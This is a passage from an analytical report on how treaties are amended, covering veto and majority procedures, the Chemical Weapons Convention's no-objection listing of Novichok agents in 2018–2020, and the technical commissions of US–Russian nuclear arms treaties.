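| Hard Majority | No | No: it must usually accept the change or leave | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

A 2013 agreement on Arctic oil spills has a Hard Veto, under which all parties must agree to an amendment in writing and complete their domestic procedures before it takes effect. The treaty on plant genetic resources for food has a Soft Veto. Its parties adopt amendments by consensus, but once two thirds have ratified an amendment, it takes effect among those that did. This allows what Bélanger and Morin call "empty promises", in which a state joins the consensus to avoid embarrassment and then does not ratify.

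The UN climate convention uses the Soft Majority rule. If consensus fails, three quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment. It takes effect after three quarters of all parties have accepted it, and it binds only the parties that accept it. Parties to the same treaty can therefore have different obligations, as has happened under the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants.

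The tropical timber agreement has a Hard Majority rule. Large majorities of both its producer and consumer members must approve an amendment. Once enough members have accepted it, the rest must accept it within 90 days or lose their membership. Only 16 of the surveyed procedures could bind a state that had neither accepted an amendment nor left the treaty. Most of these deal with minor matters or with states that have little at stake. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is in the second group, because only the three parties with a veto were able to carry out the tests it bans. A few other procedures would allow a majority to impose serious obligations on everyone, but Bélanger and Morin found no amendment completed under any of them.

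The full amendment procedures of the chemical weapons and test ban treaties come closest to a Hard Veto. They fall short of a true one, which requires every party's consent, because they can bind a state that abstains.

The two veto types make up 54 percent of the procedures, so having an amendment clause does not mean a treaty is easy to change. Procedures for annexes are looser, and 53 percent of them are Soft Majority. Bélanger and Morin find this logical because it causes fewer problems when parties have different quotas or technical standards than when they have different institutions or basic obligations. The argument holds for a list of protected species but is weaker for an annex that limits weapons.

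### Great powers and vetoes

Environmental treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to have Hard Veto procedures and less likely to have Hard Majority ones. Hard Veto treaties also tend to have the largest gaps in economic power between their parties. Bélanger and Morin suggest that because a powerful state can get its way in an ordinary negotiation, it has little reason to accept a procedure that would let weaker states outvote it. The nuclear treaties of 1963 and 1968 fit that explanation, since the nuclear powers gave themselves vetoes in both.

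China looks different, with more Soft Majority procedures in the treaties it has joined. But it has signed only 90 of the treaties in the survey, compared with an average of 174 for the states compared. The treaties it signs are also mostly large, with 102 parties on average, and large treaties tend to have Soft Majority rules whoever joins them. The pattern is therefore poor evidence of what China would accept in a small agreement on a military technology.

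### Whether easier procedures cause more amendments

Treaties with their own amendment rules have had 1.42 amendments on average, compared with 0.10 for those without. Treaties with a Soft Majority procedure average three times as many amendments as those with a Hard Veto. Both comparisons suggest that easier amendment procedures make treaties more adaptable, but there are other explanations.

One is membership, as the median Soft Majority treaty has 38 parties and the median Hard Veto treaty has 8. The two groups therefore cover different kinds of cooperation, and eight states that share a sea may have less to revise. Subject matter also differs, because a treaty that lists pollutants needs updating more often than one that sets up a research body, whatever its procedure. Negotiators who expect frequent changes also have good reason to write an easy amendment rule, in which case the need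 for change explains both the rule and the amendments. Age is a less likely explanation, because the median treaty of each type dates from 1993 or 1994.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the averages. Some treaties have a strict procedure for amending the articles and a loose one for the annexes, and a count of amendments per treaty does not separate the two. Easier procedures also do not always mean more frequent changes. Soft Veto procedures are easier to complete than Hard Veto ones, yet treaties with Soft Veto procedures have changed less often.

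Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, tried to account for some of these differences statistically. They estimated how soon the parties to 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015 would next change each treaty, by amendment or by adding a protocol. They controlled for subject, number of signatories, depth of obligations and how far the signatories' votes diverged at the United Nations. The parties had never formally changed 62 percent of the treaties. One of these is the 1977 convention against the military use of environmental modification, which stayed the same while new techniques appeared.

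After those adjustments, states changed treaties with provisions on amendments or additions at about twice the rate of treaties without them. The rate was about five times as high for amendments alone, but did not differ significantly for new protocols. This contrast is some evidence that the provisions themselves matter, because a general need for change should have produced more protocols too. However, Laurens and colleagues warn that unmeasured factors may lead drafters to plan for change and also lead states to make it.

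Who joins a treaty seems to matter more than its amendment clause. Laurens and colleagues found that changes came faster when original signatories failed to ratify or when new states joined. China and India, for example, at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no financial help. The existing parties needed these two large states, so they created a fund by full amendment in 1990, and both countries joined soon afterwards.

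*Checking for Updates* compares treaties with and without amendment clauses, and its main models do not distinguish strict clauses from lenient ones. It therefore does not directly support the idea that replacing a Hard Veto with a Soft Majority rule would make the same treaty change more often.

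## Changes that pass unless a state objects: the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties

A simplified change to the Chemical Weapons Convention does not need the amendment conference or ratifications that a full amendment requires. Under this no-objection procedure, also called tacit acceptance, a change recommended by the treaty's executive council is approved unless a state objects within 90 days. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also has a no-objection procedure, but that treaty is not in force, so all the practical experience comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

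### The steps and their deadlines

Paragraph 5 of *Article XV Amendments* sets out the procedure. A state sends the Director-General the text of its proposed change, with the information needed to judge it. The Director-General promptly passes both to all parties, the executive council and the depositary, and any party may add information. Four time limits then apply.

| Step | Time limit | Latest day, counted from the proposal |
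|---|---|---|
| The Director-General evaluates the proposal and reports to all parties | 60 days from receiving the proposal | 60 |
| The executive council recommends adoption or rejection | 90 days from receiving the proposal | 90 |
| Any party may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation | 180 |
| The change enters into force | 180 days from the notice of approval | 360 |

The four limits add up to 420 days, but the Director-General's 60 days fall within the council's 90. The treaty's wording leaves some doubt about this, because it gives the council 90 days "after its receipt" without specifying what the council receives. According to the US analysis on the FAS website, the same phrase in the test ban treaty means receipt of the proposal. Practice under the chemical weapons treaty fits that reading, since the council recommended listing Novichok nerve agents exactly 90 days after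 three states proposed it. If everyone uses the full time and nobody objects, a change therefore takes about 360 days, plus a few for sending documents.

The process can also go much faster, because the Director-General and the council may finish early and the council may recommend a different waiting period before the change takes effect. Only the 90 days for objections are fixed, so the quickest possible change takes a little over three months. The change for Libya's former weapons factory must have come close to that, since it was in force within four months of the council's recommendation, too soon for a 180-day wait.

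The Director-General must determine all the ways a proposal could affect the chemical weapons treaty and its implementation. According to an analysis on the FAS website, the equivalent evaluation under the test ban treaty is purely advisory and involves no formal approval or recommendation. The council makes the recommendation and must explain its reasons to the parties.

Each party must acknowledge the recommendation within ten days. This is a sensible precaution because the procedure treats silence as consent, and silence from a government that never received the recommendation would not show consent. The article has no provision for a state that fails to acknowledge receipt.

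Article VII(8) of the test ban treaty sets out these same steps, with the same periods of 60, 90, 90 and 180 days, the same duty to acknowledge within ten days and the same route for objections. The two treaties differ in which provisions qualify for the procedure.

### What one objection does

An objection sends the proposal to the conference of all the parties, which decides at its next session "as a matter of substance", meaning by consensus or, after a 24-hour delay for further talks, by a two-thirds vote. A single objector can therefore delay a change and force a debate but cannot block it alone, whereas a single vote against a full amendment would defeat it. Article XV does not require an objector to give reasons, so a government can easily cause this delay.

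Similarly, if the council recommends rejecting a proposal, the rejection becomes final after 90 days unless at least one state objects, in which case the proposal goes to the conference. The council therefore cannot adopt or reject a change on its own if any state objects.

How long an objection delays a change depends mostly on when it is made. The conference normally meets once a year, and in 2019 it met in the last week of November. On that schedule, an objection in early December would delay a change by almost a year, but one in mid-November by only a week or two. Sponsors who expect opposition can time their proposals to shorten the delay. If they submit a proposal in late May and each body takes its full time, the objection period ends in late November, just before the conference meets. A special session, like the one the parties held on a different subject in June 2018, could perhaps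 also shorten the delay.

### From Salisbury to a proposal

The schedules of chemicals did not change from April 1997, when the treaty entered into force, until June 2020. Throughout that time they omitted the Novichok agents, which was a known gap. Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a loose name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew of these agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to advertise a new class of weapon. The second worry applies to any public list of dangerous things, because a state that proposes an entry has to describe what it wants to control.

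Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published what he said were the agents' structures in his book *State Secrets*. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011 but found nothing to confirm such accounts. Published sources disagreed about the structures, and hardly any contained experimental data.

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had defected to Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Two police officers also fell ill. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists with the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle, and she died the following month. The United Kingdom told the executive council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, which Russia denied. An independent inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible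 for Sturgess's death, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any schedule, in April 2018. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a UNIDIR study by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, gives the fullest account of what followed. Guatemala first raised Article XV when it asked at a council meeting on 4 April whether the incident might call for a change to the schedules. Two weeks later Russia itself urged the Director-General to draft such a change.

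Neither request started the procedure, because only a state party can propose a change. Kelle thinks the governments that made such calls did not fully appreciate this. The Director-General could ask the Scientific Advisory Board for advice, and did so in May. The board found no commercial source or current use for any of the chemicals it reviewed, and it recommended that states consider whether to change the schedules. It also asked governments to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged sending anything, and it sent published papers and patents.

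The United States, Canada and the Netherlands finally submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, 226 days after the Salisbury attack.

### Two rival proposals

The joint proposal would have added two families of chemicals to part A of Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list. It defined each family by a common core with four places where the attached group of atoms can vary. The group is usually a chain of up to ten carbon atoms, and Kelle counts 879 possible chains, excluding those that form rings. Two of the places can hold any of these chains or a single hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two hold only chains and are interchangeable, so together they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. The total is 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion chemicals.

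Russia submitted a rival proposal in five parts on 29 November 2018, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Two parts covered the same families as the joint proposal but limited each chain to two carbon atoms, which reduced the number of possible chemicals from 300 billion to seven. A third added another Novichok agent. A fourth listed two families of carbamates, nerve agents chemically unrelated to Novichoks. The United States had studied them during the Cold War, and the US Army obtained patents on them in the 1980s, but it never made them into weapons. The fifth part was a group of 14 chemicals that some published sources had described as Novichoks.

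Russia complained that the families in the joint proposal might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity, especially those with the longest chains. This may well be true, and the strictest controls would serve little purpose for such chemicals. But with a list of only seven chemicals, someone could avoid the controls by making a close relative of a listed one. Since the Scientific Advisory Board had found no peaceful use for these families, covering too many chemicals would do little harm, and the case for broad entries was stronger.

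The Director-General issued an evaluation of the joint proposal on 14 December and found nothing to prevent the listing. On 14 January 2019 the council recommended the proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.

The council voted down the Russian proposal on 25 February. The Director-General had concluded that the 14 chemicals in the proposal's fifth part did not meet the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1. The council saw no obstacle to the other four parts, but Russia had submitted all five as a package. Although the Director-General's evaluation was only advice, in practice it decided the outcome. If Russia had submitted the five parts as separate changes, the council could have recommended four of them that day.

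### The bargain

On 9 April 2019, 85 days into the 90-day period, Russia objected to the approval of the joint proposal. On the same day, Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the conference in November.

Russia's objection delayed the decision but did not give it a veto. A vote on the OPCW's budget at the same conference gives some idea of what might have happened if the sponsors had put their proposal to a vote. Daily reports by Richard Guthrie, collected in the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), record that Russia and China opposed the budget and prevented consensus. After the 24-hour delay, it passed by 106 votes to 19. With 125 states voting, opponents would have needed 42 votes to stop it. Support for a budget is not a reliable guide to support for listing a nerve agent, but Russia would have had to more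 than double the number of states on its side.

The sponsors also had reasons to avoid a vote. In June 2018 a special session had voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Seventeen months later, China, Iran, Russia and Syria were still criticizing that decision, and some opponents argued that it was illegitimate because it lacked consensus. A listing adopted by majority would have legally bound Russia, but Russia could have disputed its legitimacy for years on the same grounds.

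Russia proposed on 30 April that the four governments merge the two proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal refused and insisted that the conference decide on each separately. Costanzi and Koblentz write that by then Russia could see that the 14 disputed chemicals would not win support, and in September it dropped them. The sponsors found the remaining four parts of Russia's proposal acceptable. Russia got the carbamates and the additional Novichok agent it wanted, and in return stopped opposing the two broad families.

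The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. According to the CWC Coalition reports, the adoption took only a few seconds. No delegation asked to speak, the chair brought down the gavel once for both decisions, and applause followed. Guthrie thought few people would have predicted this a year earlier.

Separate decisions also let each side keep its own account of why the change was needed. The preamble to the OPCW's decision on the joint proposal recalls the incidents in Salisbury and Amesbury and the loss of life. The decision on the Russian proposal refers only to "existing risks and threats". Neither text names a culprit or contains the word "Novichok", so Russia could join the consensus on both without admitting anything.

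### Where the 600 days went

The Director-General notified the parties of the result on 10 December 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The process took 600 days from the submission of the joint proposal.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General's evaluation | 16 October to 14 December 2018 | 59 |
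| Council's examination | 14 December 2018 to 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Objection period, until Russia objected | 14 January to 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Negotiation and wait for the conference | 9 April to 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Preparation of the formal notice | 27 November to 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Wait for entry into force | 10 December 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 180 |
| Total | | 600 |

If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have passed on 14 April 2019 and taken effect around 11 October, on the 360-day timetable. The objection therefore delayed the change by about 240 days. Most of that delay was the wait for the annual conference, but the governments used the time to reach their bargain. They might not have settled sooner at an earlier meeting.

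The final 180 days are harder to justify. By 27 November every party had accepted the change or declined to oppose it, and the conference could have set a shorter period. With a wait of 30 days, the listing would have taken effect in January 2020. Governments need time to write new rules and prepare declarations, but these chemicals had no known commercial use, so few companies can have needed half a year to adapt.

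The procedure caused only part of the delay. Another 226 days passed between the Salisbury attack and the first proposal, and Western governments had known about Novichoks for about two decades before that. Shorter deadlines would not have helped while no state was willing to make a proposal.

### What the listing changed

Novichok attacks were already illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general definition of a chemical weapon. Listing the agents in the treaty's annex changed what states must declare and open to inspection.

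A state with a small-scale production facility for the newly listed chemicals now has to give the OPCW its location and a detailed description. The state must also report other sites that work with these chemicals for protective, research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. The OPCW inspects these facilities, and the state declares their planned activities in advance each year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, are exempt.

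For some of the chemicals, the change only tightened existing controls, because a broad entry in Part B of Schedule 2 already covered part of one of the two families in the joint proposal. The agent reportedly used in Salisbury belongs to the other family.

The listing also improved the OPCW's ability to recognise the agents. The organisation has since added several of them to the database of analytical data that inspectors and laboratories use to identify chemicals in samples. Kelle infers that at least some states have had something to declare, but it is unclear how many.

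States do not have to declare facilities that they dismantled before the change took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz apply this to Shikhany, the site where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, Novichoks were originally developed. Russia announced in April 2018, a month after Britain accused it of the Salisbury attack, that it would demolish the institute there. If it finished before 7 June 2020, it would not have to declare it. A long public notice period gives honest operators time to prepare for inspection, but it also gives others time to clear up. Whether or not Russia needed more time, its objection added 240 days to the process.

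### What the lists still leave out

Costanzi, a chemist, and Koblentz, a biodefence specialist, welcomed the change but argued that it did not go far enough. The parties listed the single Novichok agent from the Russian proposal but left the rest of its family uncontrolled. They also omitted another family that Mirzayanov had described. Many carbamates fall outside the two listed families, and some are allegedly as potent as VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents on the original schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended a thorough survey of the known carbamate agents, followed by further listings.

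Costanzi and Koblentz published this advice in April 2020. In August, little more than two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent of the Novichok group. The OPCW found that the chemical was not on the schedules, although it combined features of two of the new entries. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of this kind of gap.

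Kelle is right that no list will ever be complete, but adding to the lists is still useful. A state that wants to make an unlisted nerve agent has to develop one or find an old design that nobody has controlled, and each sensible listing leaves fewer unlisted agents to choose from. Listing also has practical limits, because long definitions of chemical families are clear to chemists but not to customs officers. Kelle notes that researchers have proposed software to match a chemical to its entry, but non-specialists would need tools simple enough for routine use, and the parties would have to agree on how to evaluate them.

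There is also some doubt about how dangerous certain agents are. Mirzayanov reported that Novichoks were at least as toxic as VX, but computer modelling published in 2019 did not support his figures. The parties had to decide with incomplete evidence because governments with better data had reasons to keep it secret. This problem will recur whenever the best information about a threat comes from intelligence or a weapons programme.

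The question of listing arose again in 2026 with a different poison. On 14 February, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from Navalny's body showed he had died from epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. It is more toxic than VX, and chemists have been able to make it in the laboratory since the 1990s, but it is not on Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) relied on the treaty's general definition, under which any use of a toxic chemical to kill is use of a chemical weapon, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic. The treaty therefore did not need updating to cover this use.

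Listing epibatidine would still have a practical use, because states would have to declare facilities that make more than small amounts of it. The burden on industry would probably be light, since drug companies once studied it as a painkiller but gave up because the useful dose was too close to the dangerous one. Two other natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, have been on Schedule 1 from the start.

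No state appears to have proposed listing epibatidine, or any other change to the schedules, in 2025 or 2026. A state may still have done so, because proposals do not always become public at once. The OPCW did not publish the details of Russia's 2018 proposal, which came out in August 2019, when the US Department of Commerce asked companies how the new listings would affect them.

### A treaty that adapts, or a dispute postponed

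OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias said the listing "demonstrates the adaptability" of the convention to changing threats, as Kimball reported in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Costanzi and Koblentz called it a victory for diplomacy, with good reason. The parties were bitterly divided over Syria and Salisbury, yet they agreed to tighten controls on a weapon that one of them was accused of using. The change bound every party without ratification by national parliaments.

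Kelle is more sceptical. He describes the agreement as "a temporary island of cooperation in a sea of political gridlock" and asks whether the technical change solved the underlying disputes about compliance or only masked them. In such disputes, the treaty allows a state to demand clarification from another under Article IX and, as a last resort, to request a challenge inspection. Britain raised the Salisbury attack in the council but did not use the formal clarification procedure.

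Events after the Navalny poisoning of 2020 support Kelle's doubts. Russia proposed a visit by an OPCW team to help clarify the facts, but it never took place. In October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other states put four questions to Russia under Article IX. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address them. Fifty-five states repeated the request that November, without seeking a challenge inspection. In March 2026 the UK government was again calling on Russia to answer questions under Article IX, this time about epibatidine.

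The two readings are compatible because they concern different things. Article XV(5) is a procedure for changing a list, and it worked. It does not establish who poisoned the Skripals, and the parties could agree on the list partly because they left that question out. There is little sign that the listing "masked" the question of responsibility by distracting governments from it, since the same governments kept pressing Russia and the British inquiry went ahead. But Kelle has a point if "masked" means that the applause in The Hague made the treaty look healthier than it was.

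The claim of adaptability also rests on a single, fairly easy case. In the treaty's first 23 years, the parties changed the schedules once, after an attack in a European city had made inaction embarrassing. The chemicals had no known commercial use, so no industry stood to lose from the listing. Russia had more reason to object, but the bargain did not require it to admit to a weapons programme or declare a site it had already demolished. A chemical with a large civilian market would be a harder test of the no-objection procedure, because many more governments would have a reason to object.

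## Technical changes agreed by two-party commissions in nuclear arms treaties

A treaty between two states needs a rule on when the two governments may agree on a change without going back to their legislatures, though it needs no rules on majorities or objections. In nuclear arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, gave much of the work of agreeing on such changes to commissions, in which delegations from each side meet to settle questions of implementation.

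New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. These limits were in a core article of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), and changing them would have required ratification. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission could make non-substantive changes without ratification. According to the US government's analysis, hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, it could make them in both the Protocol and its three annexes. The annexes covered inspections, notifications and telemetry, which is the data a missile transmits about its performance during a test flight.

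### What the New START commission could decide

The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Its discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were public unless both sides chose to keep them secret. A State Department fact sheet, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), lists its other powers. The commission could:

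- resolve questions about compliance;
- agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness";
- resolve how the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic offensive arm;
- discuss how to tell missile-defence interceptors and their launchers from the missiles and launchers that the treaty limited;
- discuss the exchange of telemetry each year;
- discuss any other issue that either side raised.

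The commission's power over new kinds of arms was potentially its most important, because it could bring a weapon under the limits by deciding that the treaty covered it. But Article V(2) gave a party only the right to raise the question. It did not oblige the other side to agree or specify how to treat the weapon in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), two senior US officials told a congressional hearing in May 2019 that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic arms that would not count under the treaty. The commission could not bring these weapons under the treaty without Russia's consent.

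### Eight agreements

The US Defense Department has published eight agreements that the Bilateral Consultative Commission signed between 2012 and 2017, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Each took effect on the day it was signed.

| No. | Date | What the agreement did | Power cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2012 | Set procedures for demonstrating telemetry recordings and playback equipment | The treaty in general |
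| 2 | February 2012 | Fixed the part of a missile's flight for which telemetry was due | The treaty in general |
| 3 | September 2012 | Let each side acquire the other's playback equipment | Additional measures |
| 4 | September 2012 | Let inspectors use equipment to detect tampering with the containers for their radiation detectors | Additional measures |
| 5 | February 2014 | Added a measurement to inspections of Trident II missiles | Additional measures |
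| 6 | October 2015 | Moved the deadline for the yearly telemetry discussion from day 65 to day 120 | Protocol changes |
| 7 | April 2017 | Revised the list of US radiation detectors and controlled access to detectors | Protocol changes |
| 8 | October 2017 | Changed the reporting dates for 2018 only | Protocol changes |

Most of this work is very detailed. The equipment list in Agreement 3 includes a keyboard, a mouse and two interface cables. Agreement 5 dealt with the covers that hide the front of a Trident II missile while Russian inspectors count its warheads. The Americans had to measure the distance from the cover to the missile's third-stage motor twice, and the average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one type of cover.

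Other agreements had more military significance. Agreement 2 required each side to share telemetry from the ignition of the first stage until the command to separate the mechanism that releases the warheads, so neither had to share data from the release itself. Agreement 8 ended one six-month reporting period on 5 February 2018 instead of 28 February. The treaty's limits took effect on 5 February, seven years after its entry into force, so the change gave each government the other's figures for that day.

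Agreement 7 came closest to changing a substantive right. It let each side put its own seals on the cases holding the inspectors' radiation detectors. If a detector proved able to measure anything other than neutrons, the inspectors had to take it out of the country. This rule restricted what inspectors could use, but it protected the inspected side, because other kinds of radiation could reveal details of a warhead's design. The two governments treated these new rights and duties as non-substantive. They must have taken "substantive" to mean the treaty's main limits and inspection rights, since otherwise the commission could have changed almost nothing.

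The two governments made a much larger decision, to extend New START, without going through the commission or the US Senate. Article XIV let them extend the treaty by up to five years beyond its original ten, and the US government's analysis states that an extension would not need the Senate's consent. They used this clause in 2021 to keep all the limits in force until 2026. The Senate had in effect approved the extension in advance when it approved the clause in 2010.

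### A commission that rewrote its own rules

New START's negotiators modelled the commission on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission of START I, the strategic arms treaty of July 1991. They also drew on the Special Verification Commission of the 1987 INF Treaty, which covered intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. According to the State Department, that commission had similar responsibilities.

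The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, but the Soviet Union broke up that December. Under a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took its place, so the treaty's commission, designed for two parties, had five. In October 1992 all five governments signed *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, which added an annex to the commission's protocol. They applied it provisionally because START I was not yet in force.

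The annex let the commission reach agreements without every party present, provided that at least two parties, including the United States, signed. The United States then sent the text to the other parties, which had 30 days to accept it or object by diplomatic note. A party that did neither was bound. An objecting party had to attend the commission's next session, unless the parties resolved the objection first. An agreement took effect only when all five had consented, so a single objection could block it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an objection only sends a proposed change to the conference.

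Any government that signed an agreement could also exempt it from the silence rule after explaining its reasons to the other signatories. Every party that had not signed would then have to accept the agreement expressly. This is a good safeguard because a single party could move a change to the stricter procedure but not to the easier one. The parties also avoided having to define in advance which changes were too important for silent consent.

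The commission's second agreement, signed the same day, was titled "corrections". Some of its changes fit the title, such as replacing one Russian word for "any" with another and raising a count of Soviet missiles from 60 to 66. But it also added a paragraph exempting silo training launchers from inspection "notwithstanding any other provisions" of the inspection protocol. The negotiators may have intended this exemption all along, but a reader who saw only the title would not expect a limit on inspections. The third agreement, which corrected the coordinates of sites, is still confidential.

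### Definitions in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against strategic ballistic missiles. Its effect depended on which systems counted as such defences, and the two governments argued about that for most of the treaty's thirty years.

An early problem involved air-defence missiles, which the treaty did not limit. A government could secretly improve them until they could shoot down strategic missiles. Article VI therefore banned both sides from giving other missiles that ability or testing them "in an ABM mode", but it did not define the phrase. Christopher Ford's *"New START" and Missile Defense* (2010) recounts how the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission worked out a supplementary agreement on its meaning in 1978. Ford, a former State Department official, is a critic of such commissions, but this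 agreement was useful. It clarified a ban without changing the treaty's text, and the US Senate did not vote on it.

The dispute over new technology went much worse. Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might one day do the same job, so they added a statement that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits in the commission and agree on them by amending the treaty.

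The wording of Article II became important after President Reagan announced his missile-defence programme in 1983. Article V banned the development and testing of space-based ABM systems. On the traditional reading, this ban covered a space-based laser, because the word "currently" in Article II only described the technology of 1972. In October 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a broader reading, under which Article II covered only the listed components. Its lawyers argued that the statement on other physical principles would otherwise have been unnecessary. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy it.

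Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the treaty allowed each side a small number of fixed, land-based defences, and that the added statement barred both sides from using lasers in them without an amendment. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record in 1987 and concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty on the traditional reading. The Reagan administration kept its research within that reading as a matter of policy but maintained that the law did not require it to. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

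In 1985, the American government announced a new reading of one word without the commission's approval. The new reading would have allowed a whole class of weapons tests. Rules on amendment give little protection if a party can reinterpret a definition on its own. The Senate responded when it approved the INF Treaty in May 1988, by requiring the president to interpret the treaty as the executive and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval.

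### The 1997 agreements and START II

By the 1990s the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed these theatre missile defences but did not define how they differed from strategic ones, and a fast enough interceptor might serve as both. The two sides used the commission to negotiate a dividing line and signed the resulting agreements in September 1997.

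Under the 1997 agreements, a land-based, sea-based or air-based theatre defence complied with the treaty if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres a second and its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Systems with faster interceptors had to meet the same target limits, but even then each government had to judge for itself whether they complied. The agreements therefore left the status of the most contentious systems unresolved.

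Neither country ratified the 1978 understanding, but the Clinton administration planned to submit the 1997 agreements to the Senate as amendments once the Russian parliament had approved START II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000). Both the understanding and the agreements set limits on what counted as a strategic defence, but by 1997 those limits affected major American weapons programmes, and many senators opposed the ABM Treaty altogether. One of the 1997 agreements also named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty.

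START II would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads, from 6,000 under START I. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) records that in 2000 the Russian parliament made the treaty's entry into force depend on US ratification of the 1997 agreements. The administration never submitted them to the Senate. START II therefore never took effect, and formal talks on START III, which would have lowered the limit to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads, never began. In December 2001 the United States announced that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

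A lighter procedure might have allowed the 1997 agreements to take effect without Senate approval, but it probably would not have saved the ABM Treaty. A president who wanted nationwide missile defences could still have withdrawn from the treaty, as President Bush did. The more avoidable mistake was making cuts in offensive weapons depend on ratification of a disputed definition in another treaty.

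### Could a commission enlarge its own powers?

When New START came before the Senate in 2010, Ford pointed out that Part Six of the Protocol listed the commission's powers and that Article XV(2) let the commission change the Protocol. He argued that the commission would therefore have "authority to define its own authority on an ongoing basis". The 1992 annex to START I's protocol gives his argument some support, because in it a commission changed its own rules, including the rule on how a state became bound by the commission's agreements.

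Stephen Hadley, formerly President George W. Bush's national security adviser, raised a narrower objection in his *Statement of Stephen J. Hadley on the New START Treaty* (2010). He opposed the commission's power to adopt additional measures "without Senate review" because such measures might restrict American missile defences, and he asked the Senate to forbid this explicitly. His testimony is about missile defence and does not discuss whether the commission could expand its own powers, although Ford cites him as an opponent of Protocol changes in general.

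Ford also noticed that the phrase "viability and effectiveness", which describes the purpose of additional measures, appears in the treaty's preamble in a passage on missile defence. He took this as a sign that the commission might rule on future American defences. The inference is weak because the preamble applies the phrase to the two sides' offensive weapons, while the commission was meant to improve the viability and effectiveness of the treaty.

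The commission could do nothing without American consent, so Russia could not use it to impose a change. The critics were more worried that an American president might agree to a change. Ford wrote that some conservatives did not trust the Obama administration to resist Russian pressure on missile defence.

The State Department's fact sheet said the commission could "in no way" alter substantive rights and obligations. The two sides could negotiate an amendment in the commission, but it would still need the Senate's approval. The position of this limit in the treaty also matters. START I confined its commission to non-substantive changes through a clause in the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, which the commission itself could change. New START put the limit in Article XV, a core article, so its commission could rewrite its list of powers but could not remove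 the limit on how it used them.

The two governments could still agree to call a change non-substantive. The power to adopt additional measures was another weakness. The fact sheet lists it separately from the power to change the Protocol, and three of the eight published agreements relied only on the additional-measures power.

### The Senate's conditions

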